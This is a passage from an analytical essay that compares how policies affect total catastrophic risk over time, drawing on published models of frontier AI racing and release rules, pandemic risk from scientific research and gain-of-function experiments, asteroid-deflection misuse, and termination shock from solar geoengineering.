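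The cap alone guarantees very little about total risk. If the hazard stayed at the cap of 0.0492 a month for all 30 months, the total risk would be 77 percent, slightly more than at full speed without a cap. The total risk is low under learn then replay because that plan keeps the hazard far below the cap most of the time. Gan notes that a limit on cumulative hazard would restrict the total risk directly, but would have the same deadline problem.

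Many people consider 75 percent much too high an estimate of the risk at full speed. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians between 5 and 10 percent. He reruns the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent. The productivity needed to keep both promises doesn't change, because he lowers the cap in proportion to the hazard. With a full-speed risk of 25 percent, the same scaling would reduce the 8 percent risk under learn then replay to just under 2 percent.

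Companies could also lower the risk without delaying development by shifting computing power from customers to safety work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) calculates that doing this extra work mainly in the early months would cut total risk from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in the lower-risk case. Customers would lose 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise have received during the 18 months.

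### Why competing developers go faster

All these plans assume that companies follow them. A company that slows down alone may lose its market to a competitor, even if every company would be better off under a common limit. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies competing for a commercial prize. Arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning. A catastrophe would destroy the value of all three, but each company considers only its own loss.

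A competing company accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Under a common rule that maximizes the companies' joint value, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. Most of the difference comes from the prize for winning the race, because no company falls behind when all of them slow down together.

| | Length of development | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
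| Three competing companies | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

The first row is an assumption, because Gan chose the strength of competition so that the companies would develop AI in 18 months. The model therefore can't show that competition makes real companies go this fast. Competition for the prize explains 65 percent of the difference in risk between the first and last rows, averaged over two ways of doing the calculation, but this share depends on the assumed danger. It is 44 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent.

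Restraint by a single company reduces risk much less than a common rule, because its competitors slow down only partially. Requiring more safety research also reduces risk less than one might expect, because companies respond by developing faster. When Gan raises the safety share from 5 to 25 percent at every company, total risk falls only to 54 percent.

Gan makes a similar criticism of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed on September 29, 2026. The signatories promised safety controls and audits, but the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit speed. In the model, such audits could reduce risk by improving safety work, but each company would gain as much as before from going faster.

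In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study how firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed amount of resources among more firms shifts the industry towards speed and raises the risk. Once the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect to lose from achieving AGI. Mergers could therefore reduce the risk in some circumstances.

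In Gan's version, each new company brings its own computing power, and the results depend on how much hazard the company adds. If the hazard from each company's systems is fixed, companies may do less capability research as their number grows, but total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

The same problem arises between countries. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) finds that a cap on monthly risk in the leading country can lower that country's risk but raise the world's. The cap slows the leader late in development, when a competitor that is still racing can catch up at a high level of capability. A government that counted only the risk from its own companies would miss this effect.

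A joint pause avoids that problem, but it may become harder to maintain. As computing power grows, a country that breaks the agreement can advance more quickly in secret, leaving the other country less time to detect the violation and respond. In the scenario, a country that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up if it breaks the agreement at the beginning of the pause, but less than six if it does so after two years. With fixed monitoring costs, voluntary cooperation lasts about 19 months in Gan's main example. Halving those costs extends it to about 32 months.

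### Comparing a release with what is already available

AI developers can also judge added risk through a marginal-risk clause in their safety frameworks, which compares a new model with what people can already do using other tools, including competitors' models. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* gives the example of a limit that allows a system to add no more than a set number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

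The argument for such a clause is that withholding a model prevents little harm if anyone can get the same help elsewhere. A cautious company would lose customers and influence while the public remained exposed to the same danger. For a single decision, this argument agrees with the total-survival rule if the release doesn't change what other companies do.

Each release becomes part of what is already available when a company assesses the next one. Suppose ten releases each add a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, given that humanity has survived the earlier ones. Every release passes a test that allows an increase of 1 percent, but together they carry a risk of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent. If ten different companies made them, no company would have broken its own rule.

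The test can also miss a risk entirely. Suppose two companies have built equally dangerous models. Releasing either one would create a 5 percent risk, and releasing the other as well would add no more. If each company expects the other to go ahead, each can truthfully say that its own release adds no risk. Both release their models, and humanity faces a 5 percent risk that it would have avoided if both had held back.

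A company's decisions also affect how fast its competitors move. Amodei defends Anthropic's existence by arguing that it could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would otherwise be. He expects competitors to copy its safety practices, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Zvi argues that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence encourages other companies to race. Whether Anthropic reduces total risk depends on whether its influence on safety practices outweighs its acceleration of the field, and an assessment of one model's direct dangers doesn't measure either effect.

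A shared limit on total risk would cap the risk that accumulates across releases. If all developers together had an allowance of 5 percent, five releases that each added 1 percent would almost use it up, and a sixth would exceed it. Governments or the companies would have to agree on who could use the allowance, and the first companies to release their models would have an advantage unless the agreement reserved a share for the others.

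## Biological research and pandemics

Total risk is harder to limit in biology than in AI, where a handful of companies could in principle share one limit, because many thousands of people use biological methods and the same methods serve both defence and attack. For example, the ability to rewrite a virus's genes may let a researcher design a vaccine sooner or make the virus deadlier.

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, converts forecasts from a tournament into yearly chances of a pandemic that kills more than 1 percent of humanity. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in short-term forecasting, expect the chance of a natural pandemic to fall from 0.07 percent a year before 2030 to 0.06 percent between 2030 and 2050. They expect the chance of an engineered one to rise from 0.04 to 0.06 percent over the same period, so the total rises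 slightly. Biosecurity experts expect both chances to rise, and the total to go from 0.32 to 0.56 percent. Clancy treats these changes as weak evidence because they are small compared with the disagreement among forecasters.

Humanity could recover from losing 1 percent of its members. Under the total-survival rule, only the rare pandemics that are far worse would count.

### A one-year pause in science

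Clancy, a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asks whether people would be better off if all science stopped for a year. In his model, small groups will eventually become able to engineer viruses deadlier than any in nature, and everyone's yearly risk of death will jump. He calls the period after the jump the "time of perils", referring only to the biological danger. A pause would delay the jump by a year but not prevent it, because scientists would then resume the same work and make the same discoveries.

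The dangerous period ends only when the world changes so much that past trends no longer apply, for example because advanced AI transforms the economy. Clancy gives this a 2 percent chance each year, so the period lasts 50 years on average. The change could be a disaster, so the end of the period doesn't guarantee safety.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the dangerous period | About 2038 | Fitted to the tournament forecasts |
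| Added yearly risk of death | 0.0021% (superforecasters) or 0.0385% (experts) | Fitted to the tournament forecasts |
| Yearly chance that the period ends | 2% | 1.6% for transformative AI, 0.3% for another economic break, 0.08% for extinction from other causes |
| Delay before research benefits the average person | 74 years | 20 years from discovery to technology, 54 for it to spread worldwide |
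| Income lost because of the pause | 0.25% in every later year | Patents that cite science, plus judgement |
| Share of gains in life expectancy due to science | 56% | Studies of child mortality, plus judgement |

The participants gave probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and Clancy inferred the starting date and the yearly risks from them. These inputs are therefore his interpretation of the forecasts, and the expert figures come from only 14 people.

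The long delay before research brings benefits favours the pause. An engineered virus could cross borders within weeks, while a new medicine takes decades to reach most of the world. Even so, Clancy finds that the pause does more harm than good if extinction is left out. In his preferred version of the model, a dollar spent on science does 69 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year if there is no dangerous period. The figure falls to 68 with the superforecasters' estimate of the risk and 48 with the experts'. Pausing becomes worthwhile only if the added risk of death is above 0.13 percent a year, which is more than three times the experts' estimate and somewhat worse than repeating Covid-19's 2021 death toll every year.

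The pause does so badly because its benefit is temporary. People already alive when the danger would have begun face one less year of extra risk. Anyone born later spends a whole life in danger with or without the pause, but is a little poorer and less healthy because of the lost year of research.

### Counting extinction

Extinction changes the answer because it would also destroy any future after the dangerous period. The experts' forecasts imply a 1 in 4,400 chance of extinction in each year of that period, and the superforecasters' imply 1 in 625,000.

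Given the experts' figures, the health and income from a year of science are worth about 8 days of the present welfare of everyone alive. That year also carries a 1 in 4,400 chance of losing the future. The benefit and the risk balance if the future is worth 4,400 times 8 days, or roughly 95 years of present welfare. If it is worth more, people should prefer the pause. With the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth about 19,000 years. A simpler version of the model, in which science has a lasting effect on population growth, raises these thresholds to 472 and about 91,000 years.

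Clancy also expresses the thresholds as discount rates, assuming a constant population whose income grows by 1 percent a year. Someone who accepts the experts' forecasts should favour the pause if they discount future welfare at less than 1.4 percent a year, but the threshold falls to 0.05 percent for someone who accepts the superforecasters' forecasts. Clancy thinks the superforecasters are more likely to be right.

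The total-survival rule gives no weight to income, so in this model it favours the pause with either set of forecasts, though the gain is small. On the experts' figures, the dangerous period carries a total extinction risk of 1.13 percent. Starting that period a year later removes one of its 50 expected years and lowers the risk to 1.11 percent. On the superforecasters' figures, the risk falls from 0.0080 to 0.0078 percent.

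### When postponing the danger helps

The pause lowers extinction risk in the model because it delays the start of the danger without delaying the end. Clancy considers two ways this assumption could fail. The published literature may already contain the discoveries that would let terrorists engineer a pandemic once AI makes them usable, in which case a pause can't delay the start. Science may also end the danger, through better vaccines, detection and treatment, in which case a pause delays the end.

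| Does the start depend on new research? | Does the end depend on new research? | Effect of a one-year pause on the time in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | One year shorter |
| Yes | Yes | No change |
| No | No | No change |
| No | Yes | One year longer |

If the dates when the dangerous period begins and ends both depend on research, a lasting increase in the pace of research would shorten that period, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. There is some evidence that research would help end it. The US institute for infectious diseases received large funding increases in response to AIDS and later to fears of bioterrorism, and about 5 percent of new scientific papers after May 2020 concerned Covid-19. The experts in the tournament also seem to expect the danger to decline. Their forecasts imply that, if neither AI nor another disaster has already transformed the world, the yearly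 chance of a large engineered pandemic will fall from 0.41 percent in 2030–2050 to 0.13 percent later in the century.

Clancy gives a one-half chance that the start of the dangerous period depends on new discoveries, and the same chance that faster science can reduce the danger. If the two questions are independent, each row of the table is equally likely, and a pause leaves the expected time in danger unchanged. Clancy himself multiplies these two chances by a one-in-four chance that the experts are right about the size of the risk, and gets about a 6 percent chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. He doesn't treat this as a final verdict because he distrusts models that go so far beyond historical experience.

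Postponement can also help if people use the extra time to improve protection. Clancy considers the opposite case, where better-run research brings the danger forward by a year but also makes each dangerous year safer. The dangerous period lasts 50 years on average, so starting it a year early adds about 2 percent to the time spent in it. To offset this, the research must cut the yearly extinction risk by about 2 percent. Clancy guesses that a typical year of science would cut it by only 0.26 percent, in line with its effect on ordinary mortality. Research aimed directly at defences might reduce it much more. He recommends pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate goals in most fields, except where the dangers are unusually clear, as in experiments that enhance pathogens.

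### How the danger grows with the number of people

Clancy assumes that the yearly danger jumps once and then stays level. It would keep rising if more and more people learned how to cause a catastrophe. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, models this with two numbers. E is the number of people or groups able to end civilisation, and P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that civilisation lasts y years is

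C = (1 − P)^(E × y)

The hazard rate is close to E × P, so the median survival time is about 0.7 ÷ (E × P). Doubling the number of capable people halves that time.

Nobody knows of a genetic technique that could end civilisation, but Sotos estimates how many people could use one if it appeared. He searched the medical database PubMed and found about 180,000 authors with at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each of them had only a 1 in 156 million chance per year of using the technique, civilisation's median survival time would be 600 years.

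If E grows at a rate r, the cumulative hazard after y years is E × P × (e^(ry) − 1) ÷ r, where E is the starting number. A median of M years then shrinks to

ln(1 + r × M) ÷ r

If the median survival time is 600 years with a constant number of capable people, growth of 1 percent a year in that number shortens the median to 100 × ln 7, or about 195 years, which Sotos gives as approximately 190. By then the number of capable people has grown sevenfold. At 2 percent growth, the median is 128 years.

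Defences can offset this growth. Sotos's E counts only people who could succeed despite existing defences, so better defences lower it. If research triples the number of people who know how to make a weapon, new defences must stop at least two thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded against the old ones to keep the hazard from rising. If the number grows by 1 percent a year, defences have to improve at about the same rate.

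The model is pessimistic in assuming that the first attempt always works and that people learn nothing from near misses. Its survival times are for a civilisation able to communicate across space, which survivors might rebuild, so they are not estimates of the time to extinction. The model may also be too optimistic, because it assumes that everyone has the same small chance of attacking. That average would be meaningless if even one person learned the technique in order to use it.

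### Experiments that make pathogens more transmissible

Some virologists create dangerous strains to study them. In the best-known experiments, researchers altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between mammals. Supporters hope that knowing which mutations to look for will help health agencies spot a natural threat early and prepare vaccines. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) reports that 22 virologists then announced their interest in doing similar work with another bird flu, H7N9.

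In *Moratorium on research intended to create novel potential pandemic pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) called for a halt to such research until a credible, quantitative risk assessment was complete. They support most research on dangerous organisms and say scientists can do nearly all of it with little or no risk of a pandemic. They used records of staff infections in laboratories at the second-highest safety level to estimate the pandemic risk from work on virulent, transmissible influenza. Those records suggest at least 2 infections per 1,000 laboratory-years (one laboratory-year is one laboratory working for one year). Allowing for the chance that an infected worker starts an outbreak that nobody can contain, they put the risk of a pandemic at 0.01 to 0.1 percent per laboratory-year.

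*Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015) corrects the original paper's estimated death toll to a range of 20 million to 1.6 billion. Multiplying the low estimates of pandemic probability and deaths, and then the high ones, gives an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year.

Ron Fouchier, who led some of the H5N1 experiments, started from the same data and reached a very different answer. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the debate, he calculated that his precautions would allow one pandemic every 33 billion years. He put the chance of an escaped infection at one in a million per year for his ten-person laboratory, about 2,000 times lower than the rate in the general record. Critics replied that the record already reflects routine vaccination and prompt treatment at many laboratories, so Fouchier could not count those measures again.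 They also pointed to recent escapes from high-security government laboratories. Their objection seems sound. A particular laboratory may well be safer than average, but a figure of one in 33 billion leaves almost no room for a mistake in the calculation.

The US government then paid the consultancy Gryphon Scientific for a fuller assessment. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports Gryphon's estimate that accidents in this research in the United States have a 0.002 to 0.1 percent chance of causing a global pandemic each year. The paper doubles this estimate to include deliberate misuse and multiplies the result by four to cover other countries, which gives 0.016 to 0.8 percent a year, still a fiftyfold range. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), who work at Gryphon, call for basic research on biosafety to reduce the risk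 of accidents.

A small risk in each laboratory adds up. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts 14 laboratories that were working in 2017 on bird flu modified to spread through the air between mammals. At the rates Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated, ten years of work in all 14 would carry a total pandemic risk of 1.4 to 13 percent.

To lower total risk, the research would have to prevent more danger than this. Suppose a pandemic of similar severity otherwise has a 2 percent chance of starting each year, and the ten years of research let governments prevent a tenth of these pandemics. By the break-even test, the benefit would have to last 7 years to offset the risk under the low estimate and 70 years under the high one. If every laboratory were as safe as Fouchier believes his to be, the benefit would need to last about a minute.

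The same periods apply to extinction if an enhanced virus is no more likely than a natural one to kill everyone. If it is five times as likely, the periods become 35 and 350 years. The required benefit also depends on what safer research could achieve. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, cite the Nuremberg Code, which permits an experiment that endangers life only if its benefits offset the risk and no safer method could provide them. If safer methods would have prevented nine tenths of the pandemics that the risky experiments prevent, only the remaining tenth counts in favour of the experiments, and each period becomes ten times as long.

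### United States policy

The US government paused funding for some of these experiments in 2014 and replaced the pause with a review process in 2017. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reports that the review panel examined only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. In May 2025 President Trump ordered stricter rules. According to the University of Maine, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, then said it would end support for such work in countries of concern or where oversight is inadequate, and suspend support for the rest.

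The permanent rules came on July 20, 2026, in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. They ban federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This means research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, or reviving an extinct agent. The ban includes creating mirror organisms, which are built from mirror-image versions of the molecules of ordinary life.

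An independent panel must review any project that could produce one of these outcomes before an agency can fund it. The researchers and their institution submit an assessment of risks and benefits, with a plan to keep the work from ever becoming dangerous gain-of-function research. Under the policy, officials must also weigh possible medical benefits against the harm to society, so the ban doesn't strictly follow the added-risk rule. But the policy sets no numerical limit and doesn't require an estimate of total risk over time. It also covers harms far less severe than extinction, such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals.

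The ban does not cover all research of this kind. Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. Institutions that receive no federal money are only encouraged to follow equivalent procedures, and Jones Day (2026), a law firm, notes that stopping all such research in the United States would require further legislation. If the United States does a quarter of the world's research of this kind, as *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* assumes, even a complete national ban would remove at most about a quarter of the danger, and less if researchers moved abroad.

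The policy gave agencies until October 18, 2026 to set up the review panel and until November 17 to issue guidance. NIH said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated July 28, that projects it had already flagged would stay paused until its own requirements were in place. NIH is also rewriting its general laboratory safety rules. Its draft, *Request for Comment* (2026), would extend them from genetic engineering to all biological hazards and loosen them for low-risk work. Safer laboratories would reduce the risk of accidents while allowing the research to continue.

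Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warn that the new limits could weaken preparation for future outbreaks. If they are right, the ban resembles Policy C in the three-period example, which makes the first period safer and the later ones more dangerous. Whether the ban lowers total risk depends on how much protection the banned experiments would have provided beyond what safer research can provide, and the policy includes no estimate of this.

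## Asteroid deflection and solar geoengineering

Asteroid deflection and solar geoengineering are protective technologies whose danger depends mainly on when they exist and for how long. An asteroid defence kept ready for 10,000 years could be misused at any point in that time, although humanity would probably never need it during those years. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight, and interrupting it would be dangerous for as long as it was offsetting a lot of warming.

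### A defence that could become a weapon

*Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions* (Sagan and Ostro, 1994) argued that any method of pushing an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. At the time, some American weapons scientists were proposing to deflect asteroids with nuclear explosions. Sagan and Ostro thought the only prudent way to do this was with a series of small blasts, because a single large one might break the asteroid apart.

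They estimated that an asteroid about 1.5 kilometres across would probably kill more than a billion people, and that such an impact happens roughly once every 500,000 years. The natural risk is therefore about one in 5,000 per century. They didn't know the chance that someone would deliberately or carelessly cause an impact, but thought it was probably much higher.

Misusing deflection technology requires a suitable asteroid. In 1994 astronomers knew of about 100 Earth-crossing asteroids around a kilometre or more across. Only about one a century from this group would pass close enough to divert into Earth. But Sagan and Ostro thought about 2,000 existed, and if nearly all of them were catalogued, an attacker might need only a few years to find one and put it on a course for Earth.

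Sagan and Ostro still supported a telescope survey, which would cost about $300 million and find more than 95 percent of the threatening objects within 30 years. The survey would probably reveal a collision decades or even centuries ahead, so they recommended developing the means of deflection only after a threat was found. Better technology might make deflection cheaper and safer by then. Long-period comets are the exception, because they arrive from beyond the outermost planets with only a few months' warning. Sagan and Ostro thought comets might account for as much as a quarter of the serious impact hazard.

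### Building the system now or later

Sagan and Ostro's natural risk of 1 in 5,000 per century is 200 in a million, of which comets contribute up to 50. Suppose a permanent system would stop 90 percent of both asteroids and comets, while one built after astronomers found a threat would stop 90 percent of asteroids but no comets. Suppose also that either system carries a misuse risk of 1 in 1,000 per century while it exists, and that the later one would exist for 20 years. These assumptions about the two systems are invented to allow a comparison over one century.

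| | Natural impacts, per million | Misuse, per million | Total, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Permanent system | 20 | 1,000 | 1,020 |
| System built after a threat is found | 65 | Less than 0.1 | 65 |

The later system carries almost no misuse risk because it would probably never be built. False alarms would raise that risk only slightly. If governments started building one whenever an asteroid had a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth, they would build about 100 times for every real impact. Even then, misuse would add a risk of only about 3 in a million per century.

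A permanent system is safer than no system if its misuse risk is below 180 in a million per century, or about 1 in 5,600. To be safer than waiting, its risk must be below 45 in a million, or about 1 in 22,000, because its only advantage over the later system is protection against comets. Sagan and Ostro doubted that civilisation could afford an adequate comet defence, and expected it to bring even less acceptable risks.

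These are the chances of a global catastrophe that most people would survive. Extinction would probably take a much larger object, like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. If such an impact happens once every 100 million years, the natural risk is one in a million per century, so a tiny misuse risk could exceed it. But a 10-kilometre asteroid has about 300 times the mass of a 1.5-kilometre one of the same density, which makes it far harder to divert.

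### How likely is misuse?

Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors, does not share Sagan's concern. Its *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* traces the idea to the Cold War, when people sometimes called it "Ivan's Hammer". There are good reasons to doubt that a government would want such a weapon. Nuclear missiles arrive within an hour, while a diverted asteroid might take years, and other countries could see it coming and try to push it away.

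This is less reassuring about someone who wants to kill as many people as possible. Sagan and Ostro had such people in mind, and cited Hitler, who ordered the destruction of Germany in 1945, as a leader whom retaliation might not deter. They conceded that many nations would watch an asteroid that was easy to divert, and that the series of explosions might be detectable, but doubted that anyone would pay to monitor nuclear explosions 300 million kilometres away. Ord, in *The Precipice*, considers a self-inflicted impact extremely unlikely but thinks it may still be a bigger risk than a natural one.

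### Planetary defence since 1994

Sagan and Ostro wrote before anyone had moved an asteroid. In September 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across that orbits a larger one. The collision shortened its nearly 12-hour orbit by about 33 minutes and changed its speed by roughly 2.7 millimetres per second. The same change in an asteroid's speed around the Sun would take about 25 years to shift its position by one Earth radius. The European Space Agency planned for its Hera mission to examine the two asteroids in 2026, according to Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing With Asteroid Orbits*.

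DART makes waiting a safer plan, because engineers now know that they can hit a small asteroid and move it. The test did little to help anyone who might want to steer a large one toward Earth. An asteroid big enough to cause a global catastrophe has hundreds of times the mass of Dimorphos, so the same collision would barely change its course.

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024, and by February 2025 they put its chance of hitting Earth in December 2032 at about 3 percent. Further observations soon brought the chance close to zero. The asteroid is about 60 metres across, large enough to devastate a city but not to threaten civilisation. The case supports waiting for good orbital data before building anything to deflect an asteroid, but it shows that the warning for a small one may be eight years instead of several decades.

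Surveys have now found more than 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, and astronomers don't expect any of them to hit Earth in the next century. If these findings remove 95 percent of the asteroid risk in the calculation, the natural risk for the century falls from 200 to about 58 in a million, nearly all of it from comets. A permanent system would then need a misuse risk below about 1 in 19,000 per century to be safer than no system.

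### Starting, maintaining and ending solar geoengineering

Asteroid defences need not be used until there is an asteroid to deflect, but solar geoengineering would have to run continuously, perhaps for generations. Its most discussed form is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which high-flying jets would spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles would cool the planet without removing any greenhouse gases, and most would fall out within a year or two.

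If the spraying stopped suddenly while it was offsetting a lot of warming, temperatures would rise quickly towards the level they would otherwise have reached, which researchers call termination shock. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) cites simulations in which the planet warms by about 2°C per decade after such a stop, ten times the rate at the time. SRM360's explainer *What Is Termination Shock?* (2026) reports an estimate that species would have to migrate almost three times as fast as under moderate warming to stay in a suitable habitat.

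According to *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018), a termination shock occurs only if the cooling is large, stops suddenly and stays off for many months. The risk therefore differs between the start of the programme, the years of maintenance and the phase-out.

At the start of a solar geoengineering programme, the main risk is an unexpected side effect. Climate models suggest that about half of the eventual warming from a sudden change arrives within ten years. If the world can tolerate an extra 0.2°C of warming in a decade, it can therefore tolerate suddenly losing up to 0.4°C of cooling. A programme that added 0.2°C of cooling per decade would take 20 years to reach 0.4°C. During that time, scientists could look for side effects while governments could still stop the programme without causing intolerably fast warming.

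Once the cooling exceeds this level, the world depends on the spraying. A short interruption would still do little harm, because about 92 percent of the particles remain after a month and half of them take more than eight months to disappear. The oceans also warm slowly. SRM360 cites a study in which a one-year interruption to a large programme reduces the cooling by 20 percent, and the cooling recovers quickly once spraying resumes.

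Ending the programme safely would take a long time. Parker and Irvine calculate that limiting the extra warming to 0.2°C per decade would mean phasing the programme out over 50 years for each degree of cooling. At 0.5°C per decade, it would take 20 years per degree, but that matches the peak rate of warming in a very high emissions scenario. A slow phase-out makes the warming easier to adapt to but prolongs the period in which a sudden stop would be dangerous.

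That period can be very long. Suppose cooling rises by 0.2°C per decade, stays at its peak for 50 years and then falls at the same rate. Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, cites a risk analysis that puts the chance of nuclear war at between 0.1 and 1 percent a year. The table shows how likely such a war would be while the cooling was above 0.4°C:

| Peak cooling | Years above 0.4°C | Chance of nuclear war at 0.1% a year | Chance of nuclear war at 1% a year |
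|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4°C | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1°C | 110 | 10% | 67% |
| 2°C | 210 | 19% | 88% |

The spraying need not make war any more likely for this to matter. It could make a war's consequences worse.

### When one catastrophe causes another

Baum and his co-authors describe a double catastrophe in which a nuclear war, pandemic or other disaster causes society to collapse, and nobody can continue the spraying. Rapid warming then hits people who are already struggling to survive. Survivors might not know which crops to plant, for example, because the crops suited to each region would keep changing. Baum and his co-authors regard human extinction as a plausible worst case.

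They conclude that the decision to use geoengineering depends on whether a global catastrophe is more likely from climate change alone or from the double catastrophe. This comparison is right only if the risk from the double catastrophe excludes the harm that the first disaster would have done anyway. If a nuclear war would have ended civilisation even without geoengineering, the spraying is not responsible for that outcome. The risk added by geoengineering is the chance that civilisation would have recovered from the war alone but fails to recover from the war and the warming together.

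A rough calculation shows how much depends on that chance. *Climate change, geoengineering, and existential risk*, which assumes that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important, suggests that climate change arguably carries around a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, which geoengineering could eliminate. The calculation uses this estimate for the programme with 2°C of peak cooling and assumes that any nuclear war would stop the programme permanently. Nobody knows how much the rapid warming would raise the chance that a war ends civilisation. The programme lowers total risk only if the increase is less than about 5 percentage points when the chance of war is 0.1 percent a year, or about 1 point when it is 1 percent a year.

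*A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (Tang and Kemp, 2021) describes large-scale geoengineering as a sword of Damocles, a danger that stays dormant until some other shock sets it off. Smoke from a nuclear war could add to the cooling from the spraying, and the planet could then heat rapidly as both effects faded. Tang and Kemp found no research that modelled this combination.

Tang and Kemp's most distinctive example is a severe solar storm, which could damage power grids, satellites and aircraft electronics around the world at once, so backup aircraft on another continent might also be useless. Published estimates of the chance of a large storm over about a decade range from 0.46 to 20.3 percent. They conclude that such a storm would make termination shock highly likely if the programme was masking enough warming, but note that nobody had specifically studied how a storm would affect geoengineering.

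### Can governments prevent a sudden stop?

Parker and Irvine think termination shock is much less likely than earlier work assumed. A large programme would use hundreds of aircraft, probably flying from many bases, so a terrorist attack or an earthquake would be unlikely to disable all of it. If several countries kept spare equipment, any of them could resume spraying in the months before temperatures rose much. A government that opposed the programme couldn't end it alone, because it would have to stop every other capable country from spraying.

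Cost wouldn't be much of an obstacle either. Parker and Irvine assume that a very large programme would need $50 billion for the initial equipment and $12.5 billion a year to run. They calculate that even after a 90 percent fall in global output, restarting it would cost the world's 20 largest economies no more than 1 percent of their remaining combined output. China or the United States could pay for it alone with 1 percent of its remaining output after losing 70 percent of its economy. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21 percent.

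Tang and Kemp reply that governments often fail to buy protection even when it is cheap. They cite an estimate that three billion more doses of Covid-19 vaccine would have brought $17.4 trillion in benefits for at most $120 billion, yet production remained far too low. They also expect countries to turn to geoengineering in an emergency, when governments would want a lot of cooling and might not cooperate well. Parker and Irvine accept that a resilient system is possible but not guaranteed, and mention the failed flood defences of New Orleans as a warning.

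Backups reduce the risk from local disasters, which may be the most common reason for an interruption, but they offer much less protection against the double catastrophe. Parker and Irvine say that a global nuclear war or an unprecedented pandemic could stop the spraying despite every precaution, and these are the cases in which survivors would be least able to cope with rapid warming. Their argument is therefore good reason to expect fewer termination shocks, but weaker evidence about how geoengineering would affect humanity's chance of survival.

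There is only weak evidence that either climate change or termination shock could cause extinction. Baum and his co-authors describe a possible sequence of events and stress how uncertain its effects are. Tang and Kemp find no known way for the spraying to directly cause a global catastrophe, which they define as one that kills 10 to 25 percent of humanity and disrupts a critical global system. They consider the risks of a small, well-coordinated programme negligible, but can't say whether a large one would be worse than the warming it prevented. For now, the comparison mostly concerns global catastrophes from which humanity could recover.

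### Baum's great downside dilemma

Baum (2014) treats geoengineering as one example of a "great downside dilemma", a choice about whether to take a risk that would greatly improve the human condition if it went well but could destroy civilisation if it went badly. An early example was the first nuclear test, in 1945. Some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they thought the chance was extremely small and went ahead.

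Baum compares the choice to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars, which a healthy person would refuse but someone sick and penniless might accept. He also imagines an advanced AI with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, when humanity has a 60 percent chance of dying out without it. If the AI would remove all the other dangers and no safer option existed, launching it would be the better choice under the total-survival rule, because it would raise humanity's chance of survival from 40 to 50 percent.

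Baum leans towards caution on geoengineering. He thinks civilisation could plausibly endure the worst of ordinary warming but collapse if geoengineering suddenly stopped. If so, he writes, abstaining may be best, however painful the warming and however unlikely a sudden stop. Under the total-survival rule, this conclusion holds only if ordinary warming has no chance of ending civilisation. But Baum also describes warming scenarios in which heat and humidity across much of the world's land would at times exceed what the human body can survive, and he thinks it might then be difficult to keep civilisation intact. If civilisation could collapse with or without geoengineering, the best choice depends partly on how likely a sudden stop is.

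Some technologies reduce catastrophic risk without adding much of their own. Baum's examples include energy efficiency and, if engineers can make it work, nuclear fusion. Telescopes that find asteroids nearly qualify, although their catalogues could also help someone choose a target. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions reduces both the harm from warming and the amount of warming that geoengineering would have to offset. In the example above, reducing the peak cooling needed from 2°C to 1°C would shorten exposure to termination shock from 210 to 110 years.

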